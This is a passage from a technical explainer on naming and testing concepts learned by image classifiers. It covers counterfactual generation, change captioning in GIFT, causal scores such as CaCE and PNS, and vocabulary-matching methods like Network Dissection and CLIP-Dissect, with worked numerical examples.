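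A concept can be the overall movement of the animal. Unit 278 consistently shifted the animal towards the lower right, while units 300 and 1312 caused no overall movement. Looking only at the arrows after alignment would miss unit 278's effect. The arrows also show little about changes of colour, because a brown ear can turn black without moving.

### Forty-five measurements for each image

Wehrheim and colleagues trained a segmentation model to measure changes in colour as well as shape and to link those changes to named parts. The model needs very few labelled examples because it uses the generator's internal activations, which already contain much of the information about where the parts are. The researchers marked the parts by hand in five images per class for a few classes, including 25 images for the five dog breeds.

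The nine labels for dogs were nose, snout, eyes, ears, tongue, head, body, legs and tail. For each part, a program calculates five measures:

- area, the size of the part
- luminance, its brightness
- entropy, which is low for a smooth surface and high for a varied one
- eccentricity, how elongated an ellipse fitted to the part is
- angle, the direction in which that ellipse points

Five measures for each of nine parts give 45 numbers per image. Subtracting the original image's numbers from the altered image's gives 45 changes.

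Wehrheim and colleagues checked the segmentation on another five hand-labelled images per class. It worked best for fungi, which have only two labels, cap and stem. For dogs and birds, it was better on large and common parts, so measurements of a tongue are probably less reliable than those of a body. Most errors were at the edges of a part. If the segmentation model draws an ear slightly too wide in both images, subtracting one measurement from the other largely cancels the error. The model also worked on breeds it had not seen in training, so a new breed does not necessarily need new labels.

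### How many parts change at once

If one unit changes only the ears, it is easy to name. If it changes everything a little, a short name will not do. Wehrheim and colleagues measure this difference with a sparsity score. For a list x of k changes,

s(x) = (√k − ‖x‖₁ / ‖x‖₂) / (√k − 1)

Here ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the changes, ignoring minus signs, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. For the areas of the nine parts, k = 9 and √k = 3.

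Suppose the ears change by 4, the head by 1, and nothing else changes. Then ‖x‖₁ = 5 and ‖x‖₂ = √(16 + 1) = 4.12, so

s = (3 − 5 / 4.12) / (3 − 1) = 0.89

If only one part changes, ‖x‖₁ and ‖x‖₂ are equal and the score is (3 − 1) / 2 = 1. If all nine parts change by 1, ‖x‖₁ is 9 and ‖x‖₂ is 3, so the score is 0.

Here are four invented units, with changes in area:

| Unit | Ears | Head | Snout | Legs | Each other part | Sparsity | Draft name |
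|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +4 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.89 | Bigger ears |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | +3 | 0 | 1.00 | Bigger legs |
| C | +2 | +2 | +2 | 0 | 0 | 0.63 | Bigger head, ears and snout |
| D | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | 0.00 | Everything bigger |

Unit A may well have a single meaning despite scoring below 1. Larger ears can cover part of the head, so the visible head shrinks even if the dog's skull is the same size. A cut-off of exactly 1 would therefore reject many units with clear names.

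The score also doesn't depend on the size of the effect. Changes of 0.04 and 0.01, which are too small to see, score the same 0.89 as changes of 4 and 1. An analyst should discard units that change almost nothing before sorting the rest by sparsity.

The score can include all 45 changes instead of nine, but it then counts changes in several measures of one part as if they were changes in several parts. A unit that changed all five measures of the ears equally and nothing else would score 0.78. The score also depends on how one scales the measures, since angles and areas have different units.

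### Searching the table instead of looking at every unit

Wehrheim and colleagues started from 100 images for each of several dog breeds, varied each of the 2,048 units separately, and took the median change in each part. Even with one altered image per unit for each starting image, that is 204,800 comparisons per breed, which a program can make without anyone looking at the images. The result is a table with a row for each unit and a column for each measurement.

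To see how the classifier represents ears, a user can now sort a column and look at the top few rows. With this ranking, Wehrheim and colleagues found some units that lengthen the ears and others that turn the snout. Units with large effects on brightness often had large effects on entropy too, but not always. The unit that most affected the entropy of the head made the head's colour much smoother but hardly changed its brightness. A person watching 2,048 sequences could easily have missed this change or described it as "lighter fur".

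Only a few units had high sparsity scores, and these differed between breeds. They included units for longer legs, larger eyes and longer ears. Most units had small effects, and the distribution of effects looked roughly like a bell curve. Wehrheim and colleagues conclude that several units together usually represent one feature. The measuring step could also vary a direction from an SAE instead of a single neuron, provided that the direction belongs to the layer that the regression covers.

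Clustering the lists of changes grouped units with similar effects. In some clusters the units affected one part, and in others they affected a combination such as snout, ears and head. A person could look at a few units from each cluster and give the whole cluster one draft name. This method groups units by what they do to an image, whereas ACE and SegDiscover group pieces of images by what they look like. Two units that are highly activated by very different images could therefore end up in the same cluster because both make the ears longer.

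The predicted class can be another column. Wehrheim and colleagues called a unit relevant to a class if varying it changed the class's probability by more than 0.15 on average. Some units were relevant to several breeds, and the unit relevant to the most breeds affected properties such as colour and snout length. For Border Collies, varying any single unit made little difference, so a search limited to single units would wrongly suggest that no visible property matters to that class.

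Measurements can also detect changes that people miss. Wehrheim and colleagues gradually altered the activations for a pug until the classifier labelled it a Chihuahua. The images just before and after the switch looked the same, although the classifier's probability jumped. The measurements showed that the ears grew steadily throughout, while their brightness levelled off after the switch.

### What the measurements cannot show

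The table covers only labelled parts. If a unit adds a collar to the dog or grass behind it, all 45 changes may be close to zero because the nine labels include neither, and the unit will seem to do nothing. The arrows might reveal some of these changes, but only if a person looks at them. Adding one column for the background and another for the total difference between the two images would help. A person could then inspect the units that have a large total difference but small changes in the labelled parts.

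A concept that the generator cannot draw is a more serious problem, because no extra column can reveal it. Unlike the generator in StylEx, StyleGAN-XL was trained without the classifier. Wehrheim and colleagues assume that classifiers use many of the features that a generator can draw. That is plausible for the ears and fur of dogs, but the StylEx experiment on retinas shows that the assumption can fail badly when the important details are small.

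*Linking in Style* used only generated images, and Wehrheim and colleagues do not consider the method ready for real photographs. It also does not work for vision transformers, because they represent separate regions of an image, which StyleGAN-XL's latent space does not. Many of the models that researchers now train SAEs on, including CLIP and DINOv3, are vision transformers. Finally, a regression trained on very different classes would favour large-scale features over details such as the shape of an ear.

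A row of changes gives only a draft name for the concept. A name like "longer ears" describes what the generator drew, so it still needs a detection test on real photographs.

### Diffusion models in place of GANs

A diffusion model makes an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. It can draw a wider range of scenes than most GANs, but different starting noise gives a different picture even if nothing else changes. *FeatInv* (2025) uses a diffusion model to convert a classifier's activations back into images, once unchanged and once with a concept turned up or down. Both runs use the same random seed so that the difference between the images comes from the concept rather than the noise. *Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) uses a diffusion model to draw what the individual components of a vision transformer contribute, a task for which GANs such as StyleGAN-XL are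 poorly suited.

*DifCluE* (Jain, Sangroya and Vig, 2025) looks for several directions within one class. It compresses the images of the class with a diffusion autoencoder, sorts the codes into clusters with k-means, and trains a linear classifier to tell the clusters apart. The classifier's weights give one direction per cluster. In a test that put faces with blonde hair and faces with a fringe under a single label, the clusters nearly recovered the two groups. A separate classifier identified which of the two directions had been used to alter an image with 93% accuracy. An older method, DISSECT, reached 95% but must be retrained to find more directions. *DifCluE* clusters the images before altering them, whereas Wehrheim and colleagues cluster the measured changes afterwards, so only their method can group directions that have the same visible effect.

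*Explaining in Diffusion* (Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag, 2024) names concepts before discovering which ones affect the classifier, rather than after. Its method, DiffEx, uses a VLM to list attributes from broad to narrow, such as "beard" and then "goatee". It then uses an existing image editor to add each attribute to sample images and measures the average effect on the classifier. To save time, it tests narrow attributes only under the broad ones with the largest effects. DiffEx doesn't require training a generator, and it handles whole scenes. For example, it found that adding a collar makes the classifier more likely to label an animal as a dog, and that removing caviar from a plate makes it more likely to label a meal as fast food.

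Kazimi and colleagues asked 35 people to choose which of four attributes explained an edited picture of a bird. They chose correctly 88.4% of the time with DiffEx, 76.5% with StylEx and 53% with Grad-CAM, which produces heat maps. But people in the DiffEx condition also saw the attribute's name, so the result is weak evidence of which method's images are clearer. In a separate study, 50 people rated how well the edits avoided unrelated changes, giving averages of only about 3.2 out of 5. DiffEx has names for its attributes from the start, but it cannot find a property that is missing from the VLM's list.

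Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, keep the discovered directions and remove two of the main limits of *Linking in Style*. Their method, DiDAE, works on real photographs and on vision transformers. It trains a diffusion model to redraw an image from the vector z that a model such as CLIP computes for it. If feature k has the direction vₖ and the activation cₖ, then changing its activation to cₖ′ gives

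z′ = z + (cₖ′ − cₖ)vₖ

The diffusion model then generates an image from z′. The new activation stays within the range found in real images, which reduces the risk of meaningless pictures. Since each edit is a single addition, DiDAE is up to 2,000 times faster than methods that search for an altered image step by step.

To decide which features are worth a person's time, Bender and colleagues rank them by how often turning each one up or down reverses the classifier's answer. They count a reversal only if the feature changed in the new image. Images altered using a linear regression need the same check. In one example, a classifier had to distinguish between freight and passenger cars on railways. Among the SAE's 6,144 features, looking at highly activating images led to one for "trains", which doesn't explain how the classifier separates the two. The ranking instead led to features such as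 railway tracks and graffiti.

The pairs of images also showed that some names CLIP-Dissect had assigned automatically were wrong. A feature called "bin" changed the body of the railway car. The feature called "tracks" represented a central view along a track receding into the distance, rather than rails anywhere in the picture. A person had to look at only a few pairs to see this, and then decided once for the whole direction whether the classifier should use it. After Bender and colleagues retrained the classifier to rely less on the tracks, its average accuracy across the combinations of car type and tracks rose from 96.4% to 97.2%.

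## Summarising many image changes in words

A person can say that a collar has appeared on a dog, even though none of the 45 measurements by Wehrheim and colleagues covers collars. But the same pair of images may also show a brighter lawn and a slightly turned head, and the person may have to go through dozens of pairs to tell which change matters to the classifier.

A model can write the descriptions instead, a task known as change captioning. A language model can then read the descriptions of all the pairs and pick out the changes that recur. Describing the difference between two images is harder than describing one image, because a small shift in the camera or the light alters almost every pixel without changing anything worth mentioning.

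*GIFT* (Zablocki, Gerard and colleagues, 2024) builds a complete method around this idea and adds a test of the resulting summary. The results below come from the February 2025 preprint. A revised version was published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

### The four stages of GIFT

For a classifier that decides whether a car can turn right, GIFT works like this:

1. Generate counterfactual images. For each photograph, a program searches for a small alteration that reverses the classifier's answer. It might put a car in an empty lane.
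2. Describe each difference. A VLM receives both images and lists the changes, one per line, for example that the left lane was clear and now has a car in it. The prompt tells the VLM to leave out what the images have in common and not to guess.
3. Find the patterns. A language model receives all the descriptions, sorted by whether the answer went from class 0 to class 1 or the other way, and returns a short list of candidate explanations. It never learns what the two classes mean, so it cannot fall back on common sense about traffic.
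4. Test each candidate. A program checks whether the candidate tends to accompany one of the classifier's answers, then edits images to add or remove it and records whether the answer changes.

Sorting the descriptions by direction helps remove noise. An incidental change, such as a brighter dashboard, will probably turn up in both groups, while something the classifier relies on should appear in one group and disappear in the other.

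GIFT explains a classifier's answers, but the same stages could name a single discovered concept. A program would turn one feature up or down, as DiDAE does, instead of searching for an image that reverses the classifier's answer. The last stage would then check whether adding the named property makes the feature more active.

### Three scores for a candidate explanation

The tests use 200 images, half from each of the classifier's answers. A VLM first says whether the candidate concept is present in each image. From these replies Zablocki and colleagues calculate the directed information:

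DI = I(c; y) / H(c)

H(c) is the uncertainty about whether an image contains the concept c, and I(c; y) is how much knowing the classifier's answer y reduces that uncertainty. DI is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if the concept's presence or absence can always be inferred from the answer. Despite its name, DI measures only association, so a high value does not show that the concept affects the answer.

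The other two scores use edited images. If the concept is missing, the program adds it; if it is present, the program removes it. M(x) is the classifier's answer for the original image, either 0 or 1, and M(x⁺) and M(x⁻) are the answers after adding or removing the concept. The effect on one image is

M(x⁺) − M(x) if the concept was missing

M(x) − M(x⁻) if the concept was present

The causal concept effect (CaCE), which Goyal and colleagues proposed in 2019, is the average of these effects over all the images. It ranges from −1 to 1.

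The probability of necessary and sufficient cause (PNS) counts only the images that respond as expected. A concept is necessary for an answer if removing it takes the answer away, and sufficient if adding it produces the answer. For class 1, the estimate is

PNS = (images that leave class 1 on removal + images that enter class 1 on addition) / all images

Here are ten invented faces for the concept "glasses" and a classifier that answers "old" (1) or "young" (0):

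| Number of faces | Glasses in the original | Original answer | Answer after the edit | Effect on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Old | Young | +1 |
| 3 | Yes | Old | Old | 0 |
| 1 | Yes | Young | Young | 0 |
| 2 | No | Young | Old | +1 |
| 2 | No | Young | Young | 0 |
| 1 | No | Old | Young | −1 |

DI depends only on the originals. Half the faces have glasses, so H(c) is 1 bit. The classifier answers "old" for four of the five faces with glasses and one of the five without, which gives

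DI = 0.8 × log₂(0.4 / 0.25) + 0.2 × log₂(0.1 / 0.25) = 0.28

The effects add up to 1 + 2 − 1 = 2, so CaCE is 2 / 10 = 0.20. Three faces responded as expected, so PNS is 3 / 10 = 0.30.

The difference of 0.10 comes from the last face, which became "young" when it received glasses. With two classes, CaCE equals the PNS for class 1 minus the PNS for class 0. If CaCE equals the PNS for class 1, no edit changed the answer from class 1 to class 0.

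### Recovering hidden rules

Zablocki and colleagues first tested GIFT on classifiers whose rules they knew. They trained a ResNet-34 and a vision transformer on each of six rules, such as "contains a yellow rubber object", for a total of 12 classifiers. The images came from CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with up to ten simple objects.

The language model proposed between one and six candidate rules for each classifier. In 11 of the 12 cases the true rule was among them and had the highest CaCE and PNS, though in two of those cases it was the only candidate. Each summary used about 100 image pairs, but three were enough to produce the correct rule, and occasionally two.

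The exception was the ResNet-34 used to detect a red metal object. The language model proposed "red object" and "metal object" separately. Combining the two by hand raised the scores well above those of either one alone. The table gives the scores, in percent, for this case and two others, all with ResNet-34.

| Hidden rule | Candidate | DI | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyan object | Cyan object | 96.8 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
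| Cyan object | Cyan metal object | 26.0 | 50.9 | 50.9 |
| Yellow rubber object | Yellow rubber object | 44.3 | 67.2 | 67.7 |
| Yellow rubber object | Yellow object | 31.0 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Red metal object | Red object | 46.8 | 42.9 | 43.9 |
| Red metal object | Metal object | 3.6 | 11.6 | 13.6 |
| Red metal object | Red metal object (combined by hand) | 65.5 | 61.6 | 61.6 |

The researchers knew the answer when they made the combination, but it is the obvious thing for any user to try when the list has only two candidates.

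"Cyan metal object" is too narrow, but its causal scores are only about 11 points below those of the true rule, because adding a cyan metal object also adds a cyan object, and the classifier responds. For the same reason, "poodle" can score well on generated images when the feature responds to all dogs. The mistake is much clearer in DI, because many scenes contain cyan objects that are not metal. For one vision transformer, "metal object" scored only half a point higher on PNS than "red metal object", a difference of one image in 200, but its DI was 83.4%, compared with 14.7% for "red metal object".

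Zablocki and colleagues suggest that a small gap between CaCE and PNS means a candidate is either the true rule or a narrower version of it. They report a gap of at most half a point for such candidates, and zero for most. But "cyan cube", a narrower version of "cyan object", had a gap of a full point. For the vision transformer trained on red metal objects, "red object" is too broad, yet its gap was only half a point. Because the cut-off depends on one or two images, it will sometimes fail.

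On CLEVR, the true rule would have a PNS of 100% if the classifier and the edits were perfect, because every edit would reverse the answer. The classifiers were 96% to 99% accurate, but the true rules scored only 24% to 72%. Most of the shortfall must therefore come from the edits and the VLM's judgement of what each image contains. "Metal object" scored lowest, perhaps because a scene often has several metal objects and the editor has to remove them all.

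The success rate also doesn't cover rules about shape or size, which the researchers left out because the change-captioning model for CLEVR could not describe changes in either. The model might have failed entirely on a rule such as "contains a small sphere."

### An age classifier

Nobody knows the true rule of a classifier trained on photographs. For a classifier that labels faces from the CelebA dataset as old or young, GIFT proposed 27 concepts associated with "old", including "low camera angle". Zablocki and colleagues edited images only for the six concepts with a DI of at least 15%, then combined some of these by hand.

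| Concept | PNS | CaCE | DI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glasses, forehead wrinkles and eye wrinkles | 28.9 | 26.8 | 65.6 |
| Glasses and forehead wrinkles | 27.6 | 24.1 | 59.6 |
| Glasses and receding hairline | 25.4 | 24.6 | 61.4 |
| Glasses | 16.0 | 11.5 | 16.5 |
| Forehead wrinkles | 7.0 | 6.5 | 26.4 |
| Eye wrinkles | 7.0 | 6.5 | 20.7 |
| Receding hairline | 5.0 | 2.0 | 29.9 |
| Drooping eyelids | 4.0 | 2.5 | 15.4 |
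| Neck wrinkles | 3.5 | 3.0 | 28.1 |

A concept's association with the answer did not reliably predict the effect of editing it. A receding hairline had the highest DI of any single concept, but editing it changed the answer in the expected direction in 10 of 200 images and in the opposite direction in 6. Glasses had by far the largest effect but only just passed the filter, and a cut-off of 17% would have excluded them. Grey hair, at 12.3%, fell below the actual cut-off, so its effect remains unknown.

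The researchers attribute the result for glasses to the training data, in which glasses and old age are correlated. Because most single edits had little effect, they also conclude that the classifier does not depend heavily on any one attribute. That may be right, but the CLEVR results suggest that scores could also be low because many edits fail, so the order of the concepts is better evidence than the percentages.

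### A planted bias in driving scenes

The third test used photographs taken through the windscreen in city traffic. The classifier predicted whether the car could turn right. Zemni and colleagues deliberately biased it in 2023 by training it to answer "cannot turn right" whenever vehicles were on the left, although cars in the left lane do not normally prevent a right turn.

Zemni and colleagues had also run a user study with this classifier. Zablocki and colleagues report that participants who saw only photographs and the classifier's answers failed to identify the bias. Among those who saw counterfactual images, 65% found it, while the rest missed it even though cars appeared and disappeared on the left.

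GIFT produced three strong explanations for "cannot turn right":

| Explanation | CaCE | PNS |
|---|---|---|
| Dense traffic | 51 | 53 |
| Dense traffic in the left lane | 45 | 47 |
| Dense traffic close to the car | 27 | 29 |

The planted bias came second, below dense traffic, a broader explanation that sounds reasonable. A user who read only the top explanation would have missed the bias. Adding dense traffic usually puts cars in the left lane, which triggers the bias, but some of its effect may also be legitimate. Adding cars only to the other lanes would help separate the two effects.

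Comparing GIFT's success with the 65% is a little unfair to the participants, because they had to notice the bias themselves, whereas GIFT only had to include it in a list. Somebody still has to read that list and realise that the left lane should not matter, but three lines of text are much quicker to check than a set of altered photographs.

### Why differences work better than separate captions

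Zablocki and colleagues also removed parts of GIFT to see which were necessary. On the driving scenes, only the full method produced a description of the bias in words.

| Starting point | Result |
|---|---|
| A language model imagines possible biases | Missed |
| A language model reads a separate caption for each image | Missed |
| A language model reads descriptions of the differences | Found |

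A language model that was asked only to imagine biases listed 15, including the time of day, the weather and the driver's age. All are sensible guesses about driving data in general, but none involves the left lane, because the request included nothing specific to this classifier.

The separate captions covered the original and counterfactual images, grouped by the classifier's answer, so they depended on it. They typically mentioned a dark sky, street lights and yellow lines on the road. The language model listed road markings, lighting, buildings and traffic density among the differences between the two groups.

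A caption of one image has to describe a whole street, where a car in the left lane is only one of many details. The caption for the original may not mention that the lane is empty, and the caption for the altered version may not mention the new car, so the language model has nothing to compare. Even if both captions mention the lane, the differences between streets will outnumber the one difference that the counterfactual search introduced.

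Describing the change avoids both problems. The VLM compares the two pictures directly, so what they share, such as the sky and the yellow lines, is removed before anything is put into words. Wehrheim and colleagues do the same subtraction with measurements of body parts, but their method requires deciding beforehand what to measure.

On CLEVR, separate captions led to the correct rule for only 4 of the 12 classifiers, compared with 11 for descriptions of differences. Part of this gap may be due to the captioning models, since the separate captions came from Florence-2, a general model, while the change-captioning model had been trained on CLEVR scenes. A stricter comparison would use one VLM for both tasks.

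### Starting from a list of names: DiffEx

DiffEx, the method of Kazimi and colleagues, needs no change captions, because a VLM lists the attributes before any editing begins. The VLM works from a few images of the domain. For birds, one branch of the resulting tree runs from "beak" to "beak shape" and then to "hooked", "curved" and so on. DiffEx measures the influence of an attribute s on a set of sample images as

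I(s) = |average score after the edit − average score before|

DiffEx can miss narrow attributes that matter because it tests them only under the most influential broad ones. If the editor adds an ordinary beard and an age classifier's score barely changes, the search may never try a goatee. DiffEx also drops a narrow attribute if its influence is no greater than that of the broad attribute it falls under.

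Averaging can also hide an effect. Suppose an attribute raises the score by 0.4 in half the images and lowers it by 0.4 in the other half. Its influence then averages to zero, although it changed every score. The changes would also cancel in CaCE, but comparing the PNS for each class would reveal both effects.

The tree lets DiffEx make finer distinctions than GIFT's list for the age classifier. A Balbo beard, for example, made faces look older to the classifier than a full beard did. Kazimi and colleagues also found that attributes can work together. Changing lip colour or eye make-up alone had little effect on the age score, but changing both made a face look considerably younger to the classifier.

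DiffEx listed ten attributes for retinal scans, and StylEx listed four. Some of the ten, such as "glaucoma", are diagnoses rather than simple visual properties, so the result depends on whether the image editor can depict the disease accurately. When an attribute is named before the image is generated, the name can describe what the researcher requested instead of what the editor produced.

Zablocki and colleagues' failed test with imagined biases shows how easily a list can leave out the property that matters. DiffEx is more likely to include it, because its VLM sees sample images and produces a much more detailed list. But the VLM writes the tree without seeing what changes the classifier's answers. DiffEx suits domains where people already know most of the relevant vocabulary, while GIFT suits searches for unexpected properties.

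### Working without data: DEXTER

GIFT and DiffEx both start from sample images, which the owner of a classifier may be unwilling to share. *DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) needs no sample images. It adjusts a text prompt until a diffusion model produces images that strongly activate the classifier for a chosen class. A language model then uses these images to write a report on which features the classifier seems to rely on and what biases it may have.

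Carnemolla and colleagues tested DEXTER on ImageNet, on two sets of face images and on Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background tends to indicate the type of bird. They found that it explained classifiers and reported biases better than earlier methods. They also used it to find groups of images on which a classifier does badly and to reduce the bias that causes these errors.

A person shown only photographs of red fire engines can't tell whether a concept is the colour or the vehicle, and a report based on strongly activating images has the same problem. If every generated water bird sits on a lake, the images alone can't show whether the classifier needs the bird, the lake or both. The lake may also appear only because the diffusion model tends to put water birds on lakes. Pairs of images that differ in only one respect are better for separating these possibilities, so DEXTER is most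 useful for producing candidate explanations when there are no photographs to alter.

### How errors build up

Every stage of GIFT can lose the right explanation. Suppose the counterfactual generator puts a car in the left lane in half of the pairs, and the VLM mentions the car in 60% of those. Then 30% of the descriptions contain the clue, which is about 6 out of 20, or 45 out of 150.

The language model can work with such a weak signal because it reads many descriptions at once. In the driving test, Zablocki and colleagues used about 150 pairs and found that at least 20 were necessary to identify the bias reliably. Three were enough for CLEVR, and they attribute the difference to noisier captions in the driving test. Pixtral-12B, the VLM used for the driving scenes, sometimes described changes that were not in the images. Current VLMs are much stronger, so the method would probably need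 fewer pairs with them.

Adding more pairs does not correct an error that a stage makes every time. A generator that can change the appearance of cars but cannot move them will never show that their position matters. The researchers chose the counterfactual method OCTET for the driving scenes because it can add, remove and move objects. Similarly, a captioning model that has no words for shape will fail to describe changes in shape at the next stage.

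Because the final test can reject wrong candidates but cannot supply missing ones, Zablocki and colleagues recommend asking the language model for many candidates, even if most are wrong. They also tried having the language model refine its candidates using the scores, but the results were unsatisfactory, so a person still had to combine partial rules.

### When an edit changes more than it should

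The causal scores are valid only if an edit changes little besides the named concept. This condition can fail even in CLEVR's simple scenes. For a vision transformer trained to find red metal objects, the candidate "cube" had a PNS of 13.6% but a DI of only 0.2%. An added cube must have some colour and material, and the editor presumably sometimes made it red and metallic.

An image editor can make more kinds of mistakes on faces. Suppose glasses have no effect on an age classifier, but the editor tends to add wrinkles when it adds glasses. If it adds glasses to 100 young faces and the wrinkles make the classifier label 30 of them "old", the PNS over 200 images is 15%. That is almost the score GIFT reported for glasses. There is no sign that this happened, but the score alone cannot rule it out.

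In the reported results, the glasses edits moved about 32 of the 200 answers in the expected direction and 9 in the opposite direction. Glasses may affect some faces differently from others, or the editor may have altered the eyes and skin when it redrew the region. People gave DiffEx's edits mediocre ratings for avoiding unrelated changes, so such side effects are common enough to take seriously.

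A placebo edit would help measure the problem. The editor would redraw the same region without adding or removing glasses, and the researcher would count how many answers change. If redrawing alone reverses 10% of the answers, a PNS of 16% is weak evidence. A VLM could also describe each edited pair, as in the second stage, so the researcher can discard pairs with other visible changes.

Imperfect edits can still identify the better of several candidate explanations, but they do not give a reliable estimate of how often a concept determines the answer. Despite many failed edits, the true rule ranked first for all 11 CLEVR classifiers where the language model had proposed it. On driving scenes, the left-lane explanation scored highly, and the researchers knew this bias was real.

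*Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (2026) introduces FaithTrace, which doesn't need an image editor. It uses a VLM to connect a text with a direction in the classifier's activation space, then measures the text's influence on the prediction with a directional derivative. This is the rate at which the score changes for a small step in that direction, so no new image is necessary. The direction can still mix concepts. If the direction for "glasses" also points partly towards wrinkles, the influence measured for "glasses" will include that of wrinkles, just as Yeh and colleagues' direction for "cat" could include the animal's colour.

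## Naming concepts by matching them to a vocabulary

GIFT needs dozens of altered images to explain one classifier, so using it to name thousands of SAE features would take a lot of computation. It takes much less computation to prepare a list of possible names and have a program choose the closest match for each feature. The program can compare the names with the regions where a feature is active, with the feature's activations on many images, or with its direction.

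### Comparing active regions with labelled pixels

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared the image regions where each neuron is active with regions that people had labelled. Its dataset, Broden, merges five existing collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

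The method works like this:

1. Record the neuron's activation at every position in every image, and find the value that only 0.5% of these activations exceed.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the labelled image, and mark the pixels above that value.
3. For every concept, calculate the overlap (IoU) between the marked pixels and the labelled ones.
4. Give the neuron the name with the highest IoU, provided that it is above 0.04.

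Here is an invented photograph of 16 pixels, with the activation and any labels for each pixel:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 (dog, head) | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 (dog) | 7 (dog, head) | 8 (dog, head) | 0 |
| Row 3 | 1 (dog) | 6 (dog, head) | 9 (dog, head) | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 (dog) | 1 (grass) | 0 (grass) | 0 (grass) |

With a threshold of 5, the neuron is active on four pixels. All four belong to the head, which covers five pixels, so the IoU for "head" is 4 / 5 = 0.80. The dog covers eight pixels, which gives 4 / 8 = 0.50, and "grass" gets 0 / 7 = 0. The program chooses "head". In practice, the program adds up the intersections and unions over the whole dataset before dividing, so the name doesn't depend on a single photograph.

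*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that the pass mark of 0.04 is very low and unexplained, and that few neurons reach it even in the network that did best. Few reach it partly because of the activation threshold. If the sky covers 10% of all pixels and a neuron is active on only 0.5%, its IoU for "sky" cannot exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel shows sky. But if a concept covers only 0.5% of pixels, the same neuron reaches an IoU of 0.04 when less than 8% of its active pixels show the concept. The pass mark is therefore strict for large concepts and very lenient for small ones. Bau and colleagues found that changing the pass mark left the ranking of networks stable, but this doesn't show that the individual names are right.

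They also asked people whether each name described most of the highlighted regions in 15 highly activating images. For neurons that people could interpret, these are the percentages of names that raters accepted:

| Layer of the network | Names written by people | Names from Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 37% |
| Third | 83% | 54% |
| Fifth | 91% | 71% |

Broden's colours and textures were evidently too few for the early layers.

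The method can name any direction, not only single neurons. When Bau and colleagues replaced one layer's 256 neurons with random combinations of them, the number of different concepts they could match fell by 80%. This contradicts the 2013 finding by Szegedy and colleagues that random combinations seemed just as easy to interpret as single neurons. Doumanoglou and colleagues, who name their directions this way, call it a best-effort approach because limited annotations may put concepts that an algorithm found without labels at a disadvantage.

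Later versions need fewer hand-drawn masks. A 2020 version gets its masks from a segmentation model. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses a segmentation model that accepts text descriptions, including ones absent from its training data, so a researcher can add a concept by typing it.

### Comparing activations with words

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) removed the need for labelled images. It takes any collection of unlabelled images and any list of words, by default the 20,000 most common in English. CLIP scores every image against every word, which gives each word a column of scores. A neuron's average activation on each image gives another column, and the method names the neuron with the word whose column matches it best.

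The choice of matching formula makes a large difference. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the output neurons of ResNet-50, whose correct names are the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Cosine similarity between the two columns found the exact name for only 15.9% of the neurons, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate them. The best formula found it for 95%. In its simpler form, it is

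score(t) = log p(t | B) − λ log p(t)

Here p(t | B) is CLIP's probability that the word t fits the neuron's highly activating images B. The program estimates p(t) from how well the word fits the top images of the other neurons in the layer, so the second term penalises words that fit almost everything. Suppose "animal" fits the top images with a probability of 0.30 and averages 0.10 over all neurons, while "beagle" fits them with a probability of 0.20 and averages 0.01. With λ = 1 and natural logarithms, "animal" scores log(0.30 / 0.10) = 1.1 and "beagle" scores log(0.20 / 0.01) = 3.0. Without the second term, "animal" would score higher. The full version uses the top 100 images and gives slightly less weight to lower-ranked ones.

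CLIP-Dissect named every neuron in five layers of ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours on the same hardware. In a test on a classifier of places, CLIP-Dissect chose the exact name for 58% of the 267 classes whose names appear in Broden, compared with 44% for Network Dissection, even though the test favoured Network Dissection.

Accuracy is harder to measure in hidden layers, where nobody knows the correct names. Online raters scored how well CLIP-Dissect's names matched the ten most activating images, giving an average of 3.57 out of 5. Randomly chosen words averaged 2.61, so the raters were generous, and CLIP-Dissect's names scored about one point higher than random words.

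### Comparing directions with words

If the model under study is CLIP itself, a program can name its features without using any images. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors. Each feature's decoder direction lies in the same space as CLIP's word vectors, so they gave each feature the word whose vector had the highest cosine similarity to that direction, again from a list of 20,000.

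A survey with 22 responses tested the names of 15 of the SAE's 8,192 features, five each with high, intermediate and low similarity to their names, and of nine of CLIP's own neurons, named by CLIP-Dissect. For each feature or neuron, people saw 12 highly activating images from three datasets and rated whether the images shared a concept and whether the name described it. The SAE's features got better ratings on both questions, and those more similar to their names were more consistent. Some features showed a clear concept but had the wrong name. The survey was small, and the two groups differed in both the features and the naming method, so it can't show which naming method is better.

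In another test, Rao and colleagues used photographs of scenes labelled from a list of 102 attributes, and took the same list as the vocabulary for naming features. They compared the names of the SAE features active on each photograph with its true attributes and found an average overlap of 18.3%. Comparing the photographs with the attribute words directly in CLIP gave 22.0%, so using the SAE's named features lost some accuracy.

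A third experiment is better evidence because it depended on people using the names. Rao and colleagues trained a classifier with ten named features to separate land birds from water birds, using photographs where the background always matched the bird. They then kept only the features whose names referred to birds, such as "sparrow" and "gull", and dropped "forest" and "beach". Accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%, and overall accuracy rose from 82.8% to 89.4%. Dropping the bird features instead reduced overall accuracy to 60.8%. These results would be very unlikely if the names had little to do with the features, although ten features are a small sample.

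The method can't name features of DINOv2 in this way, because DINOv2 has no word vectors. CLIP-Dissect can, because it needs only the activations.

### Training a captioner on human descriptions

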